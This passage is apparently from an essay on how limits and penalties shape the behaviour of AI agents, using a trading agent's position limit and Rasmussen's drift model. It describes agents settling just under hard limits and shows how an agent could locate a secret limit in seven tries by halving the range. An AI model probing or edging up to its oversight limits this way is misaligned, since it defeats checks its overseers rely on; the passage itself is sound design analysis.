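*Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) argues that explaining accidents as drift means judging people against a predefined idea of the rational, optimal decision. This criticism applies less to Rasmussen, who also thought departures from written rules were normal and often sensible.

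His model implies that people may use up a safety margin if they know it is there, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. He thought it could be safer to show people exactly where the danger begins, and let them practise near it, than to demand a large margin that would erode unpredictably. This advice suits hazards from which people can recover. For accidents too rare and too severe to learn from, he recommended several independent layers of protection, with regular checks that each one still works.

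### Choosing the kind of limit

A stricter limit moves a cluster but doesn't remove it, as with the simulated robots. If the trading agent's limit falls from 20 to 17.9 percent, Agent A will settle near 17.9, and a 15 percent price jump will take it to 20 instead of 22.1. This makes the agent safer if harm begins at 20 percent, but only as long as the developers don't treat a year without breaches as a reason to raise the limit again.

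A gradual penalty makes agents with different gains stop at different points. Suppose the penalty per extra percentage point is zero at 15 percent and rises by 2 with each further point. An agent that gains 4 from each extra point stops at 17 percent, and one that gains 10 stops at 20. With only a hard limit of 20, both would stop at 20. But an agent that gains 12 per point goes on to 21, so a gradual penalty usually needs a hard limit as well. The designer also has to know roughly how much the agent gains, because too mild a penalty changes little, as with the smaller cut in reach for borderline posts.

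A secret limit stops working once the agent discovers it. An agent that remembers its orders and learns at once whether each was acceptable could find a fixed limit between 0 and 100 percent to within one point in seven tries, by halving the remaining range each time. Changing the limit at random prevents this search, but two agents or two companies could then behave identically and receive different verdicts, and neither could plan ahead or easily contest the result. Random audit margins also reduced clustering only modestly in He's simulation of firms. It is fairer to publish the limit and keep the timing of the checks unpredictable, as with the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

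An agent that keeps a wide margin gives up useful work. If it aims one unit higher, it gains the value of that unit in every run, but in runs that exceed the limit it also causes the harm of one extra unit over the limit. It should therefore raise its target until the chance of a breach equals the value of a unit divided by the harm of a unit over the limit. If the harm is 20 times the value, that chance is 5 percent and the margin is 1.64s. If the harm is 100 times the value, the chance is 1 percent and the margin is 2.33s.

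The rule assumes normally distributed errors and harm proportional to the excess. It fits a trading limit where a small breach means a small fine. Where one breach could cause irreversible harm, nobody can reliably estimate the ratio, so the margin has to be large enough for the worst conditions the agent might plausibly meet, with a separate safeguard for anything worse.
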